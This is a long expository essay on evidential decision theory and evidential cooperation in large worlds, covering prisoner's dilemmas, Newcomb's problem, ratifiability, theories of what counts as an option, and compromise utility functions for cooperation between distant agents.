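# Deciding to cooperate under evidential decision theory: commitments and particular acts

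## Evidential decision theory and cooperation between distant agents

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. Its two best-known schools, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), give the same advice in most everyday cases. They can disagree when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. In the standard example, two people who think in the same way each face a choice separately. EDT recommends the option that would be the best news to learn one had chosen, so it takes into account what the choice indicates about the other person. CDT recommends the option with the best expected causal effects, regardless of that evidence.

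Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies the evidential view to agents who will never meet. A big enough universe probably contains many agents who reason alike, so an agent that promotes the values of distant strangers gets evidence that some of them are promoting its own. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) develops the idea at length under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that hosts the paper, lists later work up to 2025 in its *Overview* but does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

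### Two ways of scoring an option

EDT gives each option *a* the value

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. u(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability it assigns to that outcome if it chooses *a*. The agent takes the option with the highest V. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a student who is 90 percent confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. She should weigh her options using those two probabilities. They are also the right ones to use under CDT, because studying causes the difference between them.

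CDT objects to the conditional probability when the link is only evidential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several versions of the causal rule. In the one that the philosopher David Lewis proposed, the agent considers the various hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its act, and scores each option by

U(a) = Σ P(K) u(K & a).

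The probability P(K) is not conditional on the option a. Choosing an option may be evidence that one K is true rather than another, but that evidence does not affect the option's score. In the entry's terms, an option is "auspicious" if choosing it is a sign of a good outcome and "efficacious" if it helps bring one about.

Correlation here means how much an agent's choice of an option raises the probability it assigns to another agent choosing the corresponding option. Many writers call this "acausal influence". The correlation is a fact about the agent's own credences, and a track record can be a poor guide to it. As Oesterheld points out, if two similar agents always made the same decision, the data would show no correlation because their choices never varied. Seeing one of them cooperate for the first time would still be a reason to expect the other to cooperate too.

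### One dollar for three

One small game serves as the example throughout. Each of two players can pay $1 to give the other $3. They choose separately and cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own money. The entries show what the first player gains.

| | The other pays | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First player pays | $2 | −$1 |
| First player keeps | $3 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player is $1 better off keeping the dollar, whatever the other does, but they each get $2 if both pay and nothing if both keep it.

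Suppose the other player is an exact copy, deciding deterministically in identical surroundings. Then the copy does whatever the first player does. EDT values paying at $2 and keeping at $0, so the agent pays. CDT uses the probability *p* that the agent already gives to the copy's paying. Paying is then worth 3*p* − 1 dollars and keeping is worth 3*p*, so keeping is worth a dollar more for every value of *p*.

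Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over which one is relevant to the choice. Oesterheld argues that no possible world contains two such copies choosing differently, so an agent that compares paying alone with keeping alone is comparing things that cannot happen. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, would defect however alike the players are and however sure they are of deciding alike. He reasons that the partner's choice would have been the same either way, so a player who defects is better off than if that player had cooperated. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) considered Lewis's case and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined a universe with a perfect double of himself in its other half, and said that by throwing a stone he would "quasi-cause" his double to throw one too. Leslie granted that this is not real causation, but he thought it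 just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

An agent is unlikely to meet an exact copy of itself, so near copies matter more. The correlation between two players' choices remains strong as long as their differences don't affect the reasoning that leads to the choice. In Oesterheld's examples of such differences, one player has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different font.

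Now let the likeness be weaker. Say the agent thinks the other player is 75 percent likely to pay if the agent itself pays, and 25 percent likely if it keeps its dollar. Paying is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 1 = $1.25, and keeping is worth 0.25 × 3 = $0.75. The correlation is 50 percentage points, and the net worth of paying is

0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

With correlation *c*, the expected gain from paying is 3c − 1 dollars, which reaches zero at one third. Below that, even an evidential agent keeps its dollar. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, because paying costs a dollar whatever the other player does, so 95 against 45 percent gives the same fifty cents as 55 against 5. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the loss from cooperating can depend on the other player's choice. In the prison version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, staying silent adds three years to the sentence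 if the partner confesses and one year if she does not. With 80 percent confidence that the partner will match, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so EDT recommends silence there too.

Lewis states the break-even point differently. He averages the agent's confidence that the two will decide alike over its two options, and defines *r* as the ratio of what a cooperator gives up to what the partner's cooperation brings. EDT favours cooperating when the average is above (1 + *r*)/2. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, because a correlation of *c* corresponds to an average confidence of (1 + *c*)/2. In the dollar game, *r* is one third and the threshold is two thirds. If cooperators give up very little compared with what their partner's cooperation brings, a very weak correlation is enough. In Lewis's own game, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars,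 and gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand, so *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005.

Lewis regarded this dilemma as a form of Newcomb's problem, the main test case in the field. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent who follows EDT takes only the closed box, while one who follows CDT takes both.

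CDT has strong academic support. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 39 percent of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 31 percent towards taking one. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown by specialism, 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes. The rest of the discussion is about what follows if one assumes EDT anyway.

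### From two players to a very large universe

The idea that like-minded players should cooperate without contact is older than ECL. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, named it "superrationality" in 1983, after running a game of this kind with friends and colleagues. In Oesterheld's simplified version, twenty people receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the person answering $5. Each participant gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C.

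Hofstadter thought that rational participants would work out their response to the letter, as schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13, rather than choose it. If reasoning led one participant to C, it would lead the rest there as well. This argument assumes that everyone is rational. Oesterheld prefers to base it on similarity between the participants' ways of deciding, partly because real agents have no game master to vouch for their rationality. Similarity also comes in degrees, which an evidential agent can include in its calculation. Answering C costs $5 and raises the expected gift from each of the nineteen others by $2 times the correlation, so it pays once the correlation exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percent. The required correlation falls as the number of participants grows, because the agent's choice is then evidence about more people.

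Oesterheld does not expect this reasoning to matter much on Earth. People usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices supply, and once an agent knows what the others will do, its choice tells it little more. Agents in regions that no signal can reach offer no such evidence. The case for ECL therefore moves to them, and it needs several things to be true:

- The universe, or a multiverse if there is one, is large enough to contain very many agents. Infinite space would suffice, and so would the many branches of Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics.
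- Some of these agents think about cooperation at a distance in much the same way, so that their decisions correlate.
- They have different values, and those values extend beyond their own regions. An agent that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from anything done elsewhere.
- Agents can sometimes do more for the values of others than they give up in terms of their own.

Oesterheld illustrates the last condition with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. It can continue reducing suffering and gain 1 unit by its own values, or it can set up a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with broader values. A distant agent cares mainly about art, and its world has plenty of art but also a great deal of misery that it could easily relieve. Neither agent can affect the other's decision.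 But if they reason alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence of the second's, and each does better by its own standards.

For a symmetrical case he also works out how far this should go. Let *n* agents be perfectly correlated. Each can produce b_u units for its own values, or b_other units for each of *k* others picked at random. If all of them help others, any given agent has a chance of k/n of benefiting from each of the *n* decisions, which adds up to k × b_other. So helping is better whenever

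k × b_other > b_u.

In this idealised case, an agent's own values get no priority over anyone else's. The same conclusion follows in the dollar game played with exact copies, where k = 1, the gift is 3 and the cost is 1. These conclusions depend on perfect correlation and on the agents having matching opportunities, assumptions that Oesterheld calls unrealistic.

Oesterheld answers the worry about weak correlation by appealing to the number of agents. Suppose 99.99 percent of agents elsewhere do not correlate with this decision. If the remainder number a billion, and cooperating makes each of them 1 percent more likely to cooperate, the agent can expect ten million extra cooperators. Oesterheld denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Someone who draws many balls from a box, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, can be confident of getting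 some blue ones. This reply requires the agents' decisions to be mostly independent of one another. An agent that gave a 1 percent chance to influencing everybody, and 99 percent to influencing nobody, would still be betting on a small chance of a huge effect. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concedes this, but finds such a credence hard to justify for anyone who is not already very confident in CDT. The argument also doesn't specify how many of the correlated agents share one's values. A toy model with a million agents makes this division explicit.

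Oesterheld thinks it implausible that the correlations are generally negative, so that cooperating here would be evidence of defection elsewhere. Somebody who learned that one randomly chosen agent cooperates would raise their estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. Negative correlation is also limited mathematically. If cooperation is scored 1 and defection 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 for any *n*, but it cannot fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Negative correlation is still possible with particular agents, or for one unusual agent.

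Another worry is that the argument invites cheating. If a player called Dennis can make a policy rational by adopting it, he could apparently adopt "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the others have no reason to favour Dennis, and his exception indicates that a player called Dana, reasoning in the parallel way, will make an exception for herself. A choice is evidence only about agents who respond to the same kind of reason, so cooperating on ECL's grounds is not evidence about agents who have never considered those grounds or who reject them.

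ECL also differs from acausal trade, in which one agent does something for another on condition that the other does something in return, often with each trying to simulate the other. An ECL agent makes no conditional offer. It may even help agents who could never help it, because doing so gives it evidence that others, whom it cannot help, are helping it. Oesterheld meant the argument to work under most decision theories that give weight to more than causal effects, not only EDT, although EDT gives the most direct account of what the agent's choice is supposed to accomplish, which is to change what the agent should expect of others.

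That makes it important to say what the choice is. In the dollar game this is easy, because both players can perform the same act, paying. But the agent who founds a happy society and the one who relieves misery in a world full of art are doing quite different things, and neither has an option labelled "cooperate". *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* identifies the decision they share as a more general one, a commitment to do one's best from now on for the combined values of all agents who take part. Many agents with different options might face that choice, but few will ever face the choice of whether to spend this particular sum on another's values now. The correlation between agents' choices could be well above the break-even point for the commitment and well below it for the act, so it matters which of the two an agent has decided on when it "decides to cooperate".

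## What an agent chooses: an act, an intention or a policy

Ruth earns $3,000 a month. On New Year's Day, she resolves to give a tenth of each month's pay to charity. In making this resolution, she could be choosing any of four things.

A bodily act is something Ruth does with her body at a particular time, such as pressing the button that sends $300 on 31 January. It is the simplest kind of object-level action, which is a particular act in a particular situation. An intention is her state of mind once she has decided to do something. She can intend to press the button for weeks before she presses it, and she can lose the intention without ever pressing it.

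A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation an agent might find herself in, such as sending a tenth of each month's pay, or nothing if there was none. Ruth could follow this policy all year without adopting it, by deciding afresh each month and giving a tenth each time. She could also adopt it and break it in March. A commitment is a present decision meant to settle how she will act in a range of later situations. The policy itself has no date, but Ruth makes her commitment to it on 1 January. The commitment leaves her with an intention, and if all goes well she carries it out in twelve bodily acts.

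A commitment need not bind her. A binding commitment, such as an irrevocable instruction to her employer, would make the July gift happen even if she would rather keep the money by then. Without one, she has only some degree of follow-through, which is the probability that she gives in July. How high it can be depends on whether intentions last.

Philosophers also differ over how much a policy should cover. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, finds the standard account of strategies much too narrow and argues that strategies should make future action depend on the decision situations an agent might face. Ruth's rule mentions only her pay. A fuller rule would also cover what to do if her car breaks down in July and the repair costs more than the gift. An agent could choose such a rule before or after learning which of these situations it is in.

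### What counts as an option

The formula for V gives a value to any proposition, including ones that nobody could choose. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That would be very good news, but there is no sense in which Ruth ought to bring it about. EDT therefore needs a list of options before it can recommend anything. Most discussions of a decision problem take this list as given, and the conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026) says that there is still little philosophical work on where the list comes from.

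Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965 and the usual reference point for EDT, defines an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Jeffrey was departing from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had kept acts separate from the states of the world that have probabilities. If acts are propositions, an agent can assign a probability to its own act and ask what else is likely given that act, as V requires. Treating acts as propositions also suits decisions that unfold over time. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that the same item can change from a consequence into an act and then into part of the state of the world. In January, Ruth's July gift is a possible consequence of her resolution. On 31 July it is something she can do, and in August it is a fact about the past.

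A problem arises when an agent can do something but doubts that she can. In Hedden's example, a hiker called Jane reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, but the water is thigh-deep and fast, and she has serious doubts. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 4 and being swept away −100, and that she gives an attempt an 80 percent chance of success. If "Jane fords the creek" is an option, its value is 10, because the probability of being swept away is zero given that she gets across. If the option is instead "Jane decides to ford the creek", its value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, which is less than 4, so she should turn back.

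Schwarz argues on his website that Jeffrey and Lewis did not hold the definition this case refutes, though Hedden attributes it to them. He has a point about Jeffrey at least, since Hedden himself quotes a later formulation on which an option is something the agent can be sure is true if it wishes, and Jane can't be sure she will get across. Lewis's definition has a different fault. He took an agent's options to be the most detailed propositions it can make true at will, and assumed that together they would cover every possibility. But Schwarz points out that someone who can raise a hand at will can also make it true at will that they raise a hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That proposition is more detailed, so it replaces the original one. By the same reasoning, every option entails that Caesar crossed, so the options don't cover the possibility that he didn't.

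Hedden's own remedy is to treat decisions as the only options. He requires that an agent be able to take each of its options, that it believe it can, and that any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. He supports the last requirement by imagining a double of Jane with exactly the same state of mind, who would not make it across her own creek. If both turn back, it seems unfair to criticise one and excuse the other. Fording the creek doesn't meet these requirements, but deciding to ford it seems to, since Hedden thinks that what an agent can decide depends only on its state of mind.

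So on 1 January Ruth's options are the decisions she can make that day, and a year of giving is not one of them. Hedden shows why this matters with the case of Professor Procrastinate, which he adapts from earlier writers. The professor would do best to accept an invitation to write an article and then write it, and worst to accept and not write it, but he believes that if he accepts he will put it off for ever. He ought to accept if "accept and write" is one of his options, but decline if his only options are "accept" and "decline". Hedden resolves the conflict by valuing each present decision by what the professor expects to follow from it, so the professor should decline. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of deciding, which Hedden finds attractive but does not insist on, nobody can make a decision they believe they will not carry out. If that is right, and Ruth is convinced she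 will have stopped by March, committing to the full year is not even an option for her.

In another of Hedden's cases, a churchgoer would like to stay at home tomorrow, but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church and forgives those who oversleep. If she thinks that oversleeping is by far the most likely way for her to end up at home, then under EDT being at home tomorrow has a high value, but deciding to stay at home has a low one. Hedden is surely right that she should go by the low value, because she can't decide to oversleep by accident.

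Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues against the requirement that agents with the same mind have the same options. In one example, a saver is choosing whether to invest, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel will redirect his brain if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets, so the angel does nothing. Hedden had said that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone whose decisions an outside power would block, but the saver plainly ought to have invested. Those demands therefore do apply to him, and he lacks an option that a mental duplicate without an angel would have. Hedden later limited the exemption to agents who cannot make the decision that looks best to them. Koon replies with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. The revised exemption would cover the saver in this case, yet jumping into the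 woodchipper would still be a worse choice than buying the tickets.

Koon's more general argument needs no angels. For any agent at any moment, there could be a double with exactly the same mind who dies an instant later. Deciding takes time, so the double cannot decide anything and has no options. If options depend on the mind alone, then nobody has any options, ever. I find no good way around this — 

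the demand has to go. But it does not follow that options can't be decisions, and Koon concludes only that they need not be.

Koon proposes that an option is a complete specification of what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over the next short interval. Koon concedes that this yields an absurd number of options, since setting out for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting out right foot first. If the agent is sufficiently resolute and conditions are stable, Koon allows an option to extend indefinitely into the future. A steadfast Ruth might then have the whole year of giving as an option, while a wavering Ruth could choose only what to do in the next few moments.

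The problem at the creek also arises for small movements. In an example from *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020), Schwarz is almost certain that he can raise his arms, but his muscles might just have stopped working. Raising his arms entails that he is not paralysed. So if raising them is an option, his wish not to be paralysed counts in favour of doing so, which is absurd. The causal and evidential calculations both go wrong in this way. If the option is instead deciding to raise them, the possibility of paralysis stays open, as it should.

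Schwarz thinks that Hedden is on the right track but that ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. In an example he takes from Jeffrey, a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and chooses among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "Deciding to hit the target" fits all of them, and the marksman could not describe the differences. It is also unclear why making a decision should leave anyone absolutely certain of what they decided. Schwarz therefore gives each internal state that can control behaviour its own tag in the agent's probabilities, and treats the tags as the options. A robot might give an 80 percent probability to moving left if it selects a certain tag, and lower that figure when it learns that the floor is slippery. In the same way, Ruth could learn from previous Januaries what her resolutions tend to lead to.

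The hard case for Schwarz is a demon that detects which decision an agent is about to make and causes the opposite one. An agent with good reason to turn left then decides to turn right, choosing the option with the lower expected value without being irrational. Schwarz sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He is more worried about an agent who merely suspects that a demon will strike it down before it can decide to turn left. That seems a reason against turning left, but given that the agent does decide to turn left, the probability that it was struck down is zero, so the problem in the creek case arises again for decisions.

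All of these theories have counterexamples, but the counterexamples matter little for the present question. Schwarz says that ordinary descriptions of acts are usually harmless in practice, but that one should describe decisions instead when failure is a real possibility or when it matters which decision the agent makes. Both conditions hold for a commitment to cooperate with distant strangers, because the agent may not follow through and the decision is itself supposed to be evidence.

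### Ratifiability

Jeffrey separated decisions from acts for another reason. He thought that EDT gave bad advice in the prisoner's dilemma, and he wanted to correct it without bringing in causation. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed a condition he called ratifiability, which he summarized as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." An option is ratifiable if, supposing that the agent finally chooses it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else.

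The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes this precise. Write a* for the final decision to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*).

The right-hand side is the value that doing *b* has for an agent that has finally decided on *a*. This makes sense only if the agent might decide on one thing and do another. Jeffrey's examples of how that could happen include a stroke, and a dose of truth serum that makes a prisoner confess after deciding not to.

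In the dollar game, let the other player be a copy who is certain to make the same decision. Each player then has a 1 percent chance of a slip, such as a finger landing on the wrong key, and the two slips are independent. A player who has decided to pay expects the copy to pay with probability 0.99, whatever the player's own finger does. The expected results are:

| | Player in fact pays | Player in fact keeps |
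|---|---|---|
| Having decided to pay | $1.97 | $2.97 |
| Having decided to keep | −$0.97 | $0.03 |

Keeping is a dollar better in both rows, so keeping is ratifiable and paying is not. Jeffrey's rule agrees with CDT here because the decision carries all the evidence about the copy. Once the player knows what it decided, its act provides no further evidence, so the decision is said to screen off the act from the copy's behaviour.

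That depends on the slips being independent. Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey a variant in which whatever interferes with one player is likely to interfere with the other. In the extreme case, where the slips match perfectly, a player who has decided to pay expects $2 from paying and nothing from slipping, so paying is ratifiable. A player who has decided to keep would get $2 by slipping, so keeping is not ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought the players should keep, and he gave up the idea that ratifiability could handle every case, apparently while finishing the second edition.

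Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible, since it is hard to see why one prisoner should have a stroke if and only if the other does. He is right about two ordinary prisoners, but if the prisoners are exact copies in identical surroundings, anything that makes one's finger slip will make the other's slip too. The assumption that slips are independent fits near copies, or agents in different surroundings, much better than it fits exact copies.

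Sobel's own objection does not need matching strokes. A filmgoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He is also nearly sure that a subliminal sign flashes if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the sign moves him. Sobel takes it as plain that he should stay in his seat. Yet if he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn, and going is better than staying, so going is ratifiable. If he has decided to stay, walking out anyway would also suggest that the sign had flashed, so staying is not ratifiable. Going gives him new evidence of popcorn if he had decided to stay, but not if he had already decided to go.

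Skyrms defines ratifiability without referring to a decision separate from the act. The agent supposes that it does *a*, updates its probabilities for whatever its acts cannot influence, and checks whether *a* then has the highest causal expected utility. Paying fails this test against a perfect copy even if nobody ever slips, because if the player pays, the copy pays too, and keeping would bring $3 instead of $2. Van Fraassen's variant no longer makes a difference. However, the agent must judge what its acts can influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without causal notions of this kind. The test can also fail to pick out one option. When a reliable "nice demon" rewards an agent for doing what the demon predicted, with 1 for one act and 2 for the other, both acts are ratifiable. When a "mean demon" punishes the agent for being predictable, neither act is ratifiable.

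Someone who accepts EDT has little reason to adopt Jeffrey's rule. The $2.97 in the table goes to a player who decides to pay but keeps the dollar through a slip, and a slip can't be chosen. A player who kept the dollar on purpose would have made a different final decision, and so would the copy. Jeffrey stipulated that changing one's decision does not count as failing to carry it out. If the options are decisions, an evidential agent compares deciding to pay the dollar, worth $1.98, with deciding to keep it, worth 2 cents, and decides to pay.

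### When the decision and the act give different advice

Jeffrey's distinction is still useful without his rule, because the evidence a decision carries and the evidence an act carries can differ enough to reverse EDT's advice. Return to independent slips, let each have probability *s*, and suppose that the player starts out thinking it equally likely to decide either way. Deciding to pay, as against deciding to keep, raises the probability that the copy pays by 1 − 2s. It raises the probability that the player itself pays by the same amount. The gain is therefore

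(3 − 1)(1 − 2s) dollars.

The act is a step further from the copy. It indicates what the player decided with strength 1 − 2s, and that decision indicates what the copy does with strength 1 − 2s. The correlation between the two acts is the product, so the gain from paying is

3(1 − 2s)² − 1 dollars.

Under CDT, only the cost matters, so the gain is −(1 − 2s) dollars from deciding to pay and −1 dollar from paying.

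| Chance of a slip | EDT: deciding to pay | EDT: paying | CDT: deciding to pay | CDT: paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 1% | $1.96 | $1.88 | −$0.98 | −$1.00 |
| 10% | $1.60 | $0.92 | −$0.80 | −$1.00 |
| 25% | $1.00 | −$0.25 | −$0.50 | −$1.00 |

Above a slip chance of about 21 percent, EDT favours deciding to pay over deciding to keep, but still favours keeping over paying. CDT recommends against paying however one describes the options. Here the decision affects the outcome only through the act it leads to, so a chance of slipping reduces the expected loss from deciding to pay but doesn't turn it into a gain. CDT can distinguish deciding from acting when the decision has effects of its own, as it does for the churchgoer who fears God's anger, but EDT must distinguish them even when the decision has no such effects.

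The figures for paying also depend on how unsure the player is about its own decision. As in the ratifiability comparison, a player already certain that it decided to pay learns nothing about the copy from its own act, so the gain from paying falls to −$1 however likely a slip is.

Ruth's case has the same structure but takes place over months. Suppose that her resolution has no effect except to lead to a gift of $300 in July. Under CDT, the resolution then has the same value as the gift, after allowing for the chance that she doesn't follow through. Under EDT, it also matters that the resolution is evidence about people who consider the general question of how much to give, while the gift comes from someone who remembers resolving to make it and has an unusually large repair bill.

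Ruth's case differs from the dollar game in one important way. If she keeps her money in July, the most likely explanation is that she changed her mind. Jeffrey's slips exclude changes of mind because a slip, such as a jogged finger, is not a choice. If Ruth reconsiders in July, she is making a new decision, and an evidential agent has to ask then what that decision indicates about others.

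## When agents with different options face the same decision

What a decision indicates about another agent depends on which action in that agent's situation corresponds to it. That action is the decision's counterpart action. In the dollar game, the counterpart of paying is paying. Ruth's July gift has no obvious counterpart, because an agent in a distant galaxy has no July, no car and probably no money.

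Suppose again that one agent cares only about reducing suffering and a distant one cares mainly about art. If the first founds a happy society with art and science, what it should expect the second to do depends on how their acts are matched, and the right matching can't be determined from the acts alone. A supporter of ECL would match founding the society with relieving misery, since each agent is then doing something for the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself. But one could also match it with making still more art, since both acts produce art. The first agent's generosity would then be evidence that the second is pursuing its own values as usual.

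### Fine and abstract descriptions

Two agents can be strongly correlated in one decision and hardly at all in another. Suppose two friends in separate rooms each have to draw something that would make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the drawings match. The drawings probably won't match, because each depends on the friend's memory, skill, mood and passing thoughts. But if the friends play a game that a little arithmetic reduces to two options, one of which is plainly better if both choose it, they will probably choose alike, because both can decide by doing the same short calculation. Similarly, a predictor could know whether someone would take one box in Newcomb's problem without any idea what that person would draw.

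An exact copy of an agent in identical surroundings would make the same drawing and the same move, while a stranger who reasons in a similar way can share only the move. Agents also have some control over which sort of choice they make. Ruth could base her decision about her July gift on her mood, the letter from the garage and a conversation she had that morning, but hardly anyone else will ever decide that way. Or she could set all this aside and ask whether to give up a little of what she wants when others would gain much more, which even agents who have never seen a car can ask.

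Abstraction can go too far. Nearly every agent does what seems best to it, so learning that she did what seemed best tells Ruth nothing about whether anybody is helping her. A useful description has to cover many agents and still separate the options that help others from those that don't. Leaving aside agents who share one's values, let *n* be the number who face the decision under a given description, *c* the correlation with each of them, and *g* the average worth to oneself of a counterpart action. Cooperating is worthwhile if

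n × c × g

exceeds its cost. A more abstract description usually raises *n*. It may lower *g*, because agents who all "help others" will do so in very different ways, and some will do it badly. It does nothing to guarantee *c*, since agents can face the same question and answer it by unrelated methods.

Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple rule for determining which decisions correlate. He compares the problem with one in Kant's ethics, where an agent has to identify the maxim behind an act before asking whether everyone could follow it, and nobody seems to know precisely how to do that. Still, people match decisions well enough in everyday cases. If they see Anna, who has hurt her right arm, bandage it with her left hand and call a doctor, and Bob then hurts his left arm, they expect him to use his right hand to bandage himself, not Anna, and they expect the doctor to visit him. They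 work out what Bob will do from Anna's reason for acting, which was to stop the bleeding, rather than from which arm she used.

If this is right, the suffering reducer should look at why it founded the society. It did so because others would gain a great deal while it would lose little. An art lover acting for the same reason would relieve misery.

### Clapping and giving

In an extreme case, the agents have no options in common. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each care only about their own money, and all know that they make decisions in very similar ways. They might be copies of one computer program, with instructions that differ only in telling each copy which agent it is.

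| Agent | Can do nothing, or | Cost to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clap her hands | $1 | B gets $3 |
| B | press a button | $1 | C gets $3 |
| C | hand over a dollar | $1 | A gets $3 |

Only C can help A, but A can't help C, and C has no option of clapping for money. However, A can describe her choice as one between giving money and keeping it, instead of one between clapping and doing nothing. She can reason that she would do the same in either of the other positions, so the others probably do so too. Then all three face the same decision. If A thinks that her giving makes C 50 percentage points more likely to give, she expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, as in the dollar game.

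A needs no return from B, as long as the agent who can help her decides as she does. Oesterheld makes the same point with a circle of six players, each of whom can either send $5 to the next player or take $2. Sending is worthwhile if a player's decision has a correlation above 40 percent with the previous player's, and this threshold would be the same in a circle of six thousand. Ordinary reciprocity works much less well here because, even if the players repeat the game, a reward for one player's generosity has to pass through all the others to reach her, and one unreliable player can stop it.

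The evidence may also run in only one direction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers a case where Alice's choice acausally influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. It tentatively recommends that Alice help Charlie rather than Bob. This fits the search for counterparts. Alice wants Bob to help her, and she influences his choice. The corresponding act for her is to help Charlie, who influences hers.

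The example of A, B and C is easier than anything distant agents will face. Each has only two options, the sums are equal, and everyone knows everything about the set-up. An agent that knows none of this about the others can still consider the general commitment to the combined values of all who take part in ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* rests its optimism about unlike agents mainly on three claims about this commitment:

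- Making it is a natural thing to do, and therefore salient to many different agents.
- Agents are able to make commitments of this type.
- Agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

If all this is true, the differences between the agents' concrete options no longer matter. An agent that makes the commitment gets evidence that others make it too, and each then does whatever its own circumstances allow. But such commitments are possible only if a decision made now settles something later, and the similarity must still hold when a particular agent acts on its commitment.

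The claim of salience has some support, since an agent that works out the argument for ECL will eventually ask whether to take part, whatever its world is like. But agents that ask this may still mean different things by taking part, because they may disagree about what counts as not taking part. In one of the FAQ's examples, another agent can pay $1 to give us $10, and we can transfer any sum we like to it. It is unclear what sum would correspond to its paying the dollar. Suppose the other agent can also keep its dollar and give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard this free gift as the least it could do, and count only the $10 as cooperation. The other agent might think that doing nothing means keeping its dollar and giving us nothing, in which case the free gift would also count as cooperation. If both agents resolved to "do better than nothing for the other", they would then be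 making different resolutions.

The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant. The FAQ's best guess is that these differences add uncertainty and narrow the set of possible partners, which lowers the expected value of cooperating but does not eliminate it. Neither claim comes with a calculation.

### Which combined values?

A commitment to "combined values" is incomplete until one says how to combine them. Agents who commit to different combinations have not made quite the same decision. Oesterheld explores this difficulty with a game about cake. Three players make decisions in similar ways but own different cakes and have different tastes. Each may send any amount of cake to the others, but they can't communicate, and they must all send their cake before they receive any.

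| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Owns at first | Owns after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

This exchange benefits everyone, but so do infinitely many others. Player 1 can't tell what a gift of strawberry to player 2 would indicate about the vanilla it might receive. The simplest way to carry out the exchange in the table has player 1 send nothing, so its part in the cooperative plan looks the same as acting selfishly.

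In principle EDT has an answer. If u_i is player *i*'s utility and α_1 to α_n are the players' strategies, player *i* should choose the α_i that maximises

E[u_i(α_1, …, α_n) | α_i].

But nobody knows how to assign the conditional probabilities in such a lopsided case. Oesterheld therefore proposes that the players settle on a compromise utility function u*, a single measure of how good an outcome is for all of them together. Each player finds the combination of strategies that maximises the expected value of u* and carries out its own part. The players' acts differ, but they can all choose the same u*, and one player's choosing it can be evidence that the others do too.

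One mild requirement already says a lot about u*. Suppose that whenever every player likes one prospect at least as much as another, u* ranks it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi then shows that u* must be equivalent to a weighted sum,

λ_1u_1 + λ_2u_2 + … + λ_nu_n,

with no weight below zero. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It even permits an agent to put all the weight on its own values, which would be no compromise at all.

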